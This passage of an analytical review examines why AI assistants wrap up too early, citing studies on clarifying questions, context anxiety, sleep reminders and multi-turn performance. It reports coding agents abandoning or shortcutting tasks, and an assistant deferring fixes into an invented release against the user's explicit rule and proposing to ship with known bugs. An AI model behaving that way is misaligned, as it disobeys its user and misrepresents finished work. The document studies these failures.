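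Training a model this way is harder than testing it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* notes that a reward that arrives only at the end cannot distinguish a good question from a bad one. If a conversation includes one useful question and two pointless ones and ends in the right answer, all three share the credit. According to *SpeakRL* (2025), it is uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can teach models to ask meaningful questions consistently.

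*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) suggests that training can partly teach models when to ask questions. In its task, a model had to work out which object a user meant, sometimes by asking several questions. Models trained with GRPO, a common method, still asked questions in every training run, but in one run the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. Models trained with another method, ArCHer, had more trouble with longer exchanges. When a conversation called for three questions, they asked the right number 34.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model that had only learned from examples. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* found that training on whole conversations consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulated user behaved enough like a real person.

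### When there is no right answer

The proof assumes that some reply can be graded correct. Much exploratory conversation has no such reply, and no program could check an assistant's response to the frog student. Training on conversations like hers would require human raters or a reward model, which brings back the problems of preference ratings. Right-or-wrong grading can affect these conversations only indirectly, through habits the model learned on mathematics, code and factual questions. The experiments on unanswerable problems and missing tools make this spillover plausible, but they do not measure it in open-ended conversation.

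*Incentives or Ontology* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so better scoring could teach it only to imitate abstention. This seems too strong. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gave a model credit for admitting uncertainty, the model abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, which would be hard to do without some signal of what it didn't know. The objection does hold for the student's aims, since no reward can make an assistant detect a preference she has not yet formed.

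### Changes to scoring in 2026

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the original paper, said that adding a few uncertainty tests would not be enough and that the main accuracy-based tests had to change. So far, most of the change has been in supplementary measures. The *Nature* version notes, for example, that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident.

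Ravikumar lists several other efforts, including a leaderboard that reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge, and an index by Jackson and colleagues that also subtracts a point for each error. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on that index. But Ravikumar wrote in September 2026 that the dominant benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer. The four examples in that paper date from 2019 to 2021, so they are poor evidence about the tests that leading laboratories now care about most.

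*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that a simple penalty for wrong answers ignores how a model spreads its belief over the possible answers. A model that splits its belief between two wrong answers can receive the same score as one that leans toward "I don't know" if both give the same wrong answer. A larger problem for conversation is that a scale of right, wrong and "I don't know" has no category for a useful question.

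## The view that endings are copied from human text or triggered by length limits

An assistant might wrap up a conversation because people in its training text usually do so at a similar point, or because its context window is nearly full or seems to be. Right-or-wrong grading does little to explain why an assistant would tell someone to go to bed.

### Advice to go to sleep

The Fortune article *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which reported the 8:30 a.m. reminder, found that hundreds of Reddit users had described the same behavior over several months. Some were simply told to "get some rest", and another user got the advice for the third time in one night. Some users thought the reminders were kind, while others found them annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong.

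Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behavior a "bit of a character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. His comment suggests that nobody intended the behavior but doesn't explain its cause.

Two outside experts offered Fortune their guesses. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought Claude might be repeating a phrase used in similar situations in its training text, which includes thousands of books in which people sleep at night. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, suggested that the cause might be a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message). He also suggested that a nearly full context window might prompt phrases such as "good night". He said only further research by Anthropic could settle the matter.

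Liphardt's guess fits the mistakes about time. In human writing, long and friendly conversations often end with a good night, so a model that responds to the tone of a conversation could say it at any hour. But human writing also includes many people who work until dawn. Fortune did not compare Claude with other companies' assistants, which are trained on much the same books. If those assistants rarely tell users to go to bed, something later in Claude's training must matter too.

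Derikiants's first guess is easier to check, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its website and mobile apps. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), dated two weeks after the Fortune article, does not mention sleep or rest, but it tells Claude to care about the user's "mental and physical wellbeing" throughout a conversation and never to ask the user to keep talking. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5 (2026) has the same two instructions. Together they might well make a model more likely to suggest going to bed.

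By November, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (2026) no longer had the instruction about not encouraging people to keep talking, though it kept the one about wellbeing. Running one model with and without each passage would show whether either matters. The three published prompts all date from after the complaints, so they can't rule out earlier prompts as a cause. The two later prompts also mention a reminder that Anthropic may attach to a user's message in a long conversation, but don't give its wording.

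The prompts are better evidence about early answering than about sleep. In all three, Anthropic writes that Claude "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification", and that it should ask no more than one question per reply. An assistant following this rule would offer the frog student something before asking a question, but it wouldn't need to offer a five-stage study. So in Claude's own apps, part of the habit comes from Anthropic's instructions. Those instructions can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 and Gemini, which don't run on Anthropic's prompts, also guessed which kind of football a user meant.

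Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report that accompanied the model, records a related problem. Internal pilot users complained about hesitation and early stopping, though their complaints concerned unfinished work rather than bedtime.

Claude's ability to end a chat is a separate feature. Anthropic allows it only as a last resort in cases of persistent abuse, or when a user explicitly asks for it. If Claude tells a user to go to sleep, the chat stays open and the user can keep typing.

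### Context anxiety

Derikiants's second guess has better evidence, at least in programming. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to the model. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarized its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it wrongly judged that it was almost out of room. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", a term that implies nothing about feelings.

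The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition had to tell it not to rush at both the start and the end of the prompt, because a reminder at the start wasn't enough. Switching on a version with a one-million-token window but limiting use to 200,000 tokens worked better, and after that the model stopped finishing hastily.

Cognition describes something close to an experiment. The model could still use only 200,000 tokens, but its apparent limit was much larger, and its behavior changed. This suggests that the apparent limit, rather than the amount of text, triggers the rush to finish. But Cognition gives no figures, and the version with the larger limit may have differed in other ways.

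A length limit can also act through reward. If an agent in training gets no reward when it runs out of room before finishing, but sometimes gets one for a hasty finish, reinforcement learning would favor wrapping up whenever the limit seems near. The habit could persist in products where the limit matters much less because the software condenses older text to make room. Cognition suspected that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to track its token use, because the model ran more commands in parallel early in a session and grew more cautious later. If so, the length-limit and reward explanations partly overlap.

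*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of context anxiety. Six models had to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 need 4,095. Each model attempted 270 puzzles, which gave 1,585 usable runs in total.

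Other language models then read each run's reasoning and looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write. The researchers counted a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up while making such a remark, and as "capability-driven" if it tried and got the answer wrong. The table's last column shows 4,095 moves multiplied by the paper's estimate of tokens per move, about 25 for Claude models and 13 for the rest.

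| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Output limit (tokens) | Tokens needed to write out 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

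The paper describes all of its puzzles as within the models' limits. But by its own figures, the hardest ones were too long for the two Claude models, so a remark that the answer was too long would have been correct. (The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles, so 25 tokens per move may be too high.) This affects only one of the nine puzzle sizes, but some of the "anxiety" at the top of the range may have been an accurate judgment of length.

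After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in runs with such remarks. Correct answers from those runs were 54% longer, although rushing would be expected to make them shorter. On a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid, runs with these remarks were again less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter, so the evidence for a link with accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a link with length.

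Igbinedion and colleagues trace part of the problem to poor estimates of the tokens a task needs. Models overestimated by about 24% in runs with the remarks and underestimated by 19% in the others. The researchers suggest that a model overestimates the work, gives up, and so makes its own prediction come true. But they asked for each estimate after the run, by showing the model its solution and having it count the tokens, so the estimates can't show what the model expected beforehand. The measurements show that overestimating and giving up occur together, but not which comes first.

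The remarks are also hard to identify. Three people labeled 50 samples of reasoning and agreed only moderately. Measured against their consensus, the automatic detector missed 20% of the samples with such remarks and wrongly flagged 21% of the rest.

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to train the habit away. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on reasoning that had led to a correct answer without any such remark. They trained one version only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on odd numbers. With 7 disks, the detected anxiety rate fell from 0.63 to 0.34, and the share of puzzles solved rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The model gave up much less often but still failed nearly every time, and most of those failures probably reflected a lack of ability.

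A control version was trained on all the correct reasoning, including examples where the model remarked on the length. Its accuracy on 5-disk puzzles fell from 76.7% to 46.7%, whereas the filtered training raised it to 83.3%. The test sets were small, but the contrast suggests that a model can pick up this habit by imitating examples that contain it. This matters for the copying explanation because much of post-training consists of imitating other models.

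Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with, rarely gave up in this way on the puzzles. Cognition's report concerned the limit on the context window, which filled up over a long session, while the puzzles tested the limit on the length of a single answer. The assistant was nowhere near either limit when it suggested that the frog student stop for the night, so a stock phrase from human conversation explains that remark better than a shortage of space.

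### A release that did not exist

The programmer who wrote for O'Reilly describes a harder case to explain. He was using Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, to plan an open-source project and send instructions to a separate worker agent. There was no deadline, and he had told the assistant that every outstanding fix would go into version 1.5.6, with no later version planned.

The assistant kept proposing to move work into version 1.5.7 anyway. In one report it labeled a group of problems "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7" and, in the same message, correctly quoted his rule against deferring anything. A search of about six weeks of chats found more than a dozen such episodes, including five in which the assistant directly contradicted a rule present in the conversation.

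When the user asked what the assistant meant by "carry-forward", a term it used often, it replied that it had been inventing a "phantom future release" to defer work into. Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 code-review findings. The next morning it proposed shipping with seven known bugs, citing the rule against deferral as its reason.

A full context window is a poor explanation, since the assistant could still quote the rule. Copying from human software projects is more plausible, because a model that has read thousands of lists that separate bugs to fix now from bugs to fix later may produce the second category whether or not a next version exists. If so, the model was imitating a way of organizing work rather than one fixed phrase, since it kept deferring work under other names after it dropped the term "carry-forward".

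The programmer settled on a different description, "continuation pressure". Every reply presented something finished and then set up the next action, so the conversation never reached a stopping point. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read his draft, thought that the assistant "can't leave a loop open", and that it closes every loop except the conversation itself. She saw the nonexistent release as a place to put open problems so that they no longer counted as open. The assistant closed another loop when it answered its own question before the programmer could reply.

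Soto's reading gives one explanation for behaviors that otherwise look contradictory, such as rushing to finish a release while always proposing more work. It also partly fits the frog reply, in which the assistant declared the question of age settled and then listed next steps. But it doesn't fit the sleep reminders, because there Claude was trying to end the conversation itself. The setting may explain the difference, since Claude's apps were running on instructions not to encourage further talk, or the two habits may have separate causes. Soto and the programmer both inferred their accounts from behavior alone, as he acknowledges.

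He also asked the assistant why it behaved this way, and it blamed "velocity pressure", a self-imposed push to hand over something that would run immediately. That explanation isn't reliable evidence of the cause, because a model can't directly observe the training that shaped it and writes explanations the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit. The programmer cites a 2023 paper in which Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers and then asked for explanations. The explanations were fluent but never mentioned the bias.

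He therefore had the assistant mark each claim as either something visible in the transcript or a guess about its motives, and he trusted only the first kind. The transcript showed that the assistant followed his cues, acting when he said yes and diagnosing the problem when he said no. It also showed that the assistant kept steering its self-examination toward a neat conclusion. Readers can check these observations against the transcript, but they can't check a claim like "I felt pressure" that way, and the phrase may itself come from human accounts of missed deadlines.

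Banning phrases such as "want me to" looked futile, so he eventually told the assistant to end its replies when the work was done and propose nothing further. The old endings stayed away for hundreds of turns, although he had already seen the same push appear elsewhere in other work. Soto had independently adopted almost the same rule. Both admit they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the rule and how much from their own habit of preventing the behavior.

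### Telling inherited and trained causes apart

Some early stopping may need no special explanation. An agent on a long task reaches many points at which it could decide that it is finished. Wrongly continuing only wastes some effort, but wrongly stopping even once ends the task. If the agent wrongly stops 2% of the time at each of 50 such points, it will quit early in about 64% of tasks ($1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$). Evidence of a real push toward stopping would therefore have to show more early stopping than such occasional errors would produce.

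Researchers can investigate where the push toward conclusions comes from by comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. The base model should already show the habit if it came from human text, show it only weakly if post-training strengthened it, and lack it if post-training created it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for sycophancy in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. Their work shows what a good test might look like, though it did not measure premature closure. They began with science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, which the model then adopted. Next, they looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is about to write.

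To test a head, they ran the question with the opinion, but replaced that head's output with its output from the run without the opinion. They measured how much of the original answer came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{swapped}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how strongly the model favors its original answer over the user's. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 without the user's opinion and −2 with it, and that swapping one head's output raises it to −1.3. The recovery is 0.7/6, or about 0.12, so the head accounts for roughly an eighth of the switch. A recovery of 1 would mean the head accounted for all of it.

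Chen and colleagues found one group of heads that carried the user's opinion and another, deeper in the model, that retrieved the answer. They then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and on its tuned version. Base models don't recognize "I" and "you" as user and assistant, so the researchers replaced "I believe the answer is" with a bare statement of the wrong answer for both models.

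Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models. Among the ten strongest after tuning, average recovery rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Choosing heads for their strength after tuning could exaggerate the growth, but the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads stayed at about 0.12 in both models, which suggests that most of the growth in the opinion heads was real. Post-training therefore amplified a mechanism for following stated opinions that the model already had. If premature closure works in a similar way, both human text and post-training contribute to it.

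Researchers could test for closure by giving both models the same transcript of unfinished work, cut off just before the assistant's last sentence. They would compare the probability each model assigns to a sentence that wraps up ("this is a good place to stop") and to one that carries on. They could also change only the stated time of day, or only the stated number of tokens left, to see whether either change makes wrapping up more likely. Running the test on the saved versions of Tülu 3 could show which training stage strengthened the tendency to wrap up.

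Recent base models are trained on a lot of assistant-written text that people have posted online, so one that generates "good night" too early may have learned to do so from an older chatbot's output. Showing that the habit came from people would require a base model whose training text predates chat assistants.

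## The view that quick answers serve users, and the reply that users are still forming their goals

According to the first three explanations, the push toward conclusions is a side effect of how developers build assistants. According to the fourth, quick answers are mostly good service. If someone asks for a pancake recipe without saying how many people are eating, a recipe for four is more useful than asking how many, because a cook feeding two can halve it.

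### The case for answering first

Questions take effort to answer, and people sometimes ignore them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a study in which only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions from one version of a health assistant. Some moved on to a related question, and one complained that the reply "just ends with some rhetorical questions to consider". Participants also said they valued long, comprehensive answers. But in an earlier study with other versions of the assistant, nearly everyone answered the questions, so the way an assistant asks may matter as much as people's patience.

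A draft can also be the fastest way to find out what someone wants. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who requests a personal essay and dislikes the draft's tone. When the assistant asks what tone they want, they don't know. It takes one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant for them to realize they want something restrained but still personal.

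Kim and colleagues tested this with simulated users who began with only a vague idea. They instructed two small models to help these users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that the users could not answer, and on drawing tasks its score for uncovering their preferences fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The simulation's design partly accounts for this result, because its users can't name a preference until the assistant raises it.

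Too many options can also burden users. Aljafari, Alturki and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Mubeen AI*, writing openly on behalf of MASARAT, the Saudi company that sells the Arabic-language assistant Mubeen. They say that assistants overload people with alternatives and hedge constantly, which leaves users to do the work of choosing. Their remedy is "practical closure", in which Mubeen picks the most relevant answer, plays down secondary details and asks a question only when it has to.

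One of their examples is persuasive. A user asks for the opinion of the jurist al-Shafi'i in the *Muwatta*, a book by another jurist, Malik. A typical assistant replies that it found nothing. Mubeen points out the mistake and gives al-Shafi'i's opinion from his own book, which is almost certainly what the user wanted. The evidence that users prefer this style is much weaker, since the company mentions "initial studies" but gives no figures. Mubeen is also designed to repeat key points "to provide a sense of completeness", and an assistant can create that sense whether or not it has solved the user's problem.

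### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists worked out how to value a question in the 1950s and 1960s, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recounts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply their method to assistants. Let $V_{\text{now}}$ be the expected value of the best answer the assistant can give immediately. Let $V_{\text{after}}$ be the expected value of its best answer once the user has replied, averaged over the replies the user might give. If the question costs the user $c$ in time and effort, asking pays when

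$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{now}} > c$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that an immediate answer is right 60% of the time and an answer after one question 95% of the time. Asking raises the expected value by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so it is worthwhile unless the user would give up a 35-point better chance of a right answer to avoid the question. Few people would do that to avoid saying which kind of football they mean, but some might if they had to look for old tax records to answer.

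The limit on a question's burden depends on the request. If one reading is so obvious that an immediate answer is right 90% of the time, and a question would raise that to 97%, asking is worthwhile only if its burden is below 0.07. Higher stakes raise the limit. Dong and colleagues assigned 1 point to a correct guess in an animal game and 10 points to a correct medical diagnosis, and at 10 points the limit of 0.35 becomes 3.5. A question has no value if every possible reply would lead to the same answer, however unsure the assistant is. In Dong and colleagues' tests with simulated users, an assistant that followed this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

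This version of the rule treats the first answer as final, but in a conversation the user can object to it. Suppose 100 users have the same 60% and 95% chances, and anyone who notices a wrong answer uses one turn to correct it and ends up as well off as if the assistant had asked. Asking first gives 95 right answers and takes 100 extra turns.

| Wrong answers that users notice | Right answers if the assistant answers first | Extra turns | Asking first pays when a turn costs less than |
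|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Half | 77.5 | 20 | 0.22 |
| All | 95 | 40 | Never |

If users notice every mistake, answering first is always better, because only those who get a wrong answer have to say more. The case for quick drafts therefore depends on users noticing when a draft is wrong, and on the draft being quick to read and correct. To notice the mistake, the graduate student with the frogs would have had to read a five-stage plan and know enough about frogs to see that restricting the sample to adults did not settle the question of age.

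### Asking too much

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a test in which a model receives an ambiguous request and can ask a simulated user up to five questions before it answers. The model earns one point for identifying what the user meant, and loses points for the text it writes and for questions that don't help. Its "regret" is how far its score falls below that of a reference strategy that works directly from the test's list of possible meanings.

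| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |

K2Think V2 answered correctly about three-quarters of the time but scored far below K2-V2, which almost never asked questions and was usually wrong. Ta and colleagues attribute this to too many turns, high costs and penalties. But most of the lost points were deducted for the amount of text. Llama 4 Scout asked about half as many questions and lost only about a twentieth as many points for text, so K2Think V2's low score seems to come mainly from writing so much in each turn.

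GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout make a fairer comparison. They succeeded equally often, although Scout asked almost one more question per conversation. But developers can't use the test to decide how often an assistant should ask in everyday use, because Ta and colleagues kept only requests that were visibly ambiguous and had no dominant reading. Asking also worked less well when users gave vague replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked a vague user nearly twice as many questions as a cooperative one, but found the right meaning less often (67% against 71%).

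Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, varied how many questions an agent asked. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, turned vague requests into SQL database queries. A request to "rank the products", for example, leaves out the measure to rank them by. The 171 tasks had an average of 3.6 known gaps like this, which a simulated user could fill. When the researchers told the agent to ask two questions, 64.9% of its queries gave the right result, compared with 88.9% when they told it to ask ten.

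Accuracy kept rising as the agent asked more questions, but many of the later ones were wasted. With a target of ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 questions about known gaps, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user could not answer. Going from two questions to ten raised accuracy by 24 points, or about 3 points per question. By the break-even rule, an extra question is worthwhile only if the burden of answering it is less than 0.03 of the value of a right answer. That might be true for a query used in a company's accounts, but probably not for a casual lookup.

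When the agent could decide how many questions to ask, it asked 2.3 on average and got 74.3% of the tasks right. This was better than its result with the two-question quota but well below its result with ten forced questions. In more than half of those successes, it had not asked about at least one known gap and had guessed correctly. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the same guess would fail for a user who meant something slightly different. A defender of quick answers could reply that the obvious guess is safe for many gaps.

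### Goals that do not exist yet

All these calculations assume that the user already wants something definite. Dong and colleagues' assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and every simulated user in RegretBench has one fixed meaning in mind. Jo and colleagues argue that many real users have no such goal when they start typing. People usually move from a vague idea to a specific one by thinking, sketching and trying things out, and an assistant that treats a vague idea as a finished instruction does that work for them.

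They offer several reasons why people give instructions before they know what they want. Working out what help would be useful takes effort, and people tend to prefer a quick action with an immediate result. Much of what they want is hard to put into words. Some assume that a fluent assistant will fill in whatever they left out. An empty chat box also encourages people to make a single request rather than start a discussion.

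In one of their scenarios, a person asks for advice about being unproductive without realizing that they are burnt out. Suppose the assistant suggests a daily timetable and short timed work sessions. This is **premature execution**, as with the frog plan, because the person has not yet worked out what is wrong. They leave with a plan and a feeling of progress but are still burnt out a month later, which Jo and colleagues call **false satisfaction**. Meanwhile, they may keep adjusting the timetable instead of asking why they are so tired. This is **anchoring**, in which an early suggestion limits what someone later considers.

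Anchoring weakens the case for quick drafts in particular, because people who have settled on a draft are less likely to notice that it is wrong. Kim and colleagues also warn that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result. They recommend showing several options, and in their example, drafts help the user more than questions do. So unformed goals are a reason not to give users a single finished answer, but they don't necessarily favor asking questions.

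Jo and colleagues accept that questions have a cost. They propose that an assistant should minimize

$$\mathbb{E}[M] + \lambda C$$

where $M$ is the harm done by a poorly suited reply, $C$ is the cost of gathering more information, such as the user's impatience, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the developer gives to that cost. This is much the same trade-off as in the break-even rule. What differs is that $M$ includes harm that appears only later, such as a month of unrecognized burnout.

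That harm is difficult to measure. For false satisfaction, they suggest subtracting a later rating from the user's rating at the end of the conversation, and counting any negative result as zero. A person who gives the timetable 9 out of 10 today and 5 next month would score 4. Their measure of premature execution multiplies how firmly the assistant committed, how unclear the user was, and how much the user then had to revise. This measure is flawed because a user who accepts the wrong plan and never revises it scores zero.

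In their own small test, they wrote 11 requests about writing, studying, mathematics and coding. They gave each one, with and without background about the user, to CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two models that other researchers had trained to collaborate with users, and judged the replies themselves. CollabLLM often answered too early. When a student was unsure about a calculation and did not understand why one step was necessary, the model worked through the whole calculation without explaining that step. STaR-GATE asked too many questions, and responded to a student who kept putting off math homework by asking about hobbies.

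In three requests for study advice, CollabLLM asked questions when it had no information about the user. When told that the user was depressed, it offered some reassurance and went straight to a list of study techniques. The added background seems to have made it answer sooner, although that background was a reason to find out more.

The test shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. Jo and colleagues chose the cases and decided what a good reply would be, and some of their judgements are doubtful. In one coding case, a beginner says that the program should add up the numbers from 1 to 10, yet the researchers' ideal reply begins by asking what output the beginner expected. In another, they say that CollabLLM gave a full solution without asking anything, but the reply they print ends with a question about which features to start with. They also tested none of the leading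 assistants.

### Satisfaction now and benefit later

Both sides can accept the break-even rule and still disagree about a particular conversation, because they value answers differently. If satisfaction at the end of a chat is a good measure of benefit, people's preference for quick answers is a strong argument for giving them. Jo and colleagues believe that satisfaction often doesn't match benefit. They concede that people prefer low-effort exchanges, and that slowing users down for their own good risks paternalism.

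User satisfaction alone gives little reason to change an ordinary assistant. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Among those who used a model trained to help users discover what they wanted, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10. The share was 80% for ordinary Qwen3-8B and 72% for Qwen3-8B told to help users in the same way. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Some people who used the instructed version said it "wasted time" before starting the task. The researchers did not ask participants later whether they still liked what they had written.

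A few studies measure benefit, either alongside satisfaction or instead of it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 61% of the participants with an AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. When these participants later had to work without it, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than any other group. They also did worse than they had on a test beforehand, so low ability is an unlikely explanation. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

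People can sometimes tell when an assistant helps more with an immediate task than with a later goal. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), participants rated an assistant as good for help with their current task but less good for preparing for a later exam. However, satisfaction does not always reflect how much the help benefited people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people who received useful explanations from an AI system, empty ones or none. Those with useful explanations made the smallest errors and improved most, but the groups' satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly.

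People can also like other assistant habits, such as flattery, without finding the advice more useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Participants were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

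*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, provides the closest evidence from everyday use. Some users asked for a complete message to a partner or relative, sent what Claude wrote, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Signs that people had acted against their own values in this way appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, though the analysis would have missed anyone who never returned to complain. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with potential for this kind of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

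None of these studies randomly assigned people to an assistant that answers immediately or one that leaves the question open, then measured both satisfaction and later benefit. The persistence experiment comes closest, but it used problems with right answers and tested people on solving them alone. Someone who only needs a database query may lose nothing by skipping the thinking, but the graduate student would have to carry out and defend her frog study herself.

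## How often assistants conclude too early, and what it costs

Quick answers serve users well only if most are right or the conversation can easily recover from the wrong ones. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of both conditions in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took requests that models usually handle well and had a simulated user reveal each one a little at a time.

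### One request in five pieces

One request is a school problem about a boy called Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to collect 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

The researchers split this problem into five pieces. The user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. In each later turn, the user reveals at most one of the other pieces, which are the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. Until the user mentions the melting, the obvious answer is 3 hours.

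An assistant could give that answer, ask whether anything else matters, or discuss the problem. A language model sorted each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a hedge or an answer attempt, and only answer attempts received a score. The conversation ended when an attempt was right or the user had nothing left to reveal, and the assistant kept the score of its best attempt. Guessing "3 hours" therefore did not lower the assistant's score if it changed its answer to 5 when it learned about the melting.

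Nobody told the assistants that information would arrive gradually. The simulated user, a small OpenAI model, chose whichever piece of information suited the conversation, so an assistant that asked about melting would normally have received that detail next. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had hurt the assistant in fewer than 2% of them.

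### A 39% fall

The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for software tools, solving school math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of documents. Each task had about 100 requests, and each model attempted every request ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

On average, scores were 39% lower when a request arrived in pieces than when it arrived in a single message. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. The drop varied by task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries, but only from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions. The two reasoning models' scores fell about as much as the rest.

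To check whether splitting a request had lost information or made the wording awkward, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the drop in performance comes mostly from spreading the pieces over several turns. Two turns were enough to cause a drop in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, although the 31 requests in that test were more complex than usual.

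The models might have lost the ability to solve the problems, or they might have become erratic. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues measured aptitude, which is a model's score in its best runs of a request (the 90th percentile), and unreliability, which is the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Suppose a model averages 60 out of 100 over ten requests. If it solves six of them every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each request in six runs out of ten, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 100.

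The real results were closer to the erratic pattern. Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs of the same request were about 50 points apart. The 112% is less dramatic than it sounds, because four of the tasks have all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a request that a model solves half the time as completely unreliable. The increase mainly means that models often failed at requests they could also solve, so it is worthwhile for a user to start again. Laban and colleagues advise asking the assistant to collect everything the user has said into one message, then pasting that message into a new conversation.

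Newer models' scores also fall when a request is given in pieces. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. They report that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% with complete requests to 48.5% with pieces, though its four task scores for complete requests average about 91%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports falls of at least 31% and describes a training method that closes most of the gap.

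### Whether early answers cause the failures

Laban and colleagues suspect that early answer attempts are part of the cause. They grouped conversations by how far along the first attempt came.

| First answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the turns | 30.9 |
| In the second fifth | 40.5 |
| In the third fifth | 51.7 |
| In the fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| In the last fifth | 64.4 |

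These figures cover only Python and mathematics. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted a complete answer on the first turn, so there was nothing to compare. Captions and summaries require an attempt at every turn, but on database queries and tool commands, models could have waited and usually answered before they had the information they needed.

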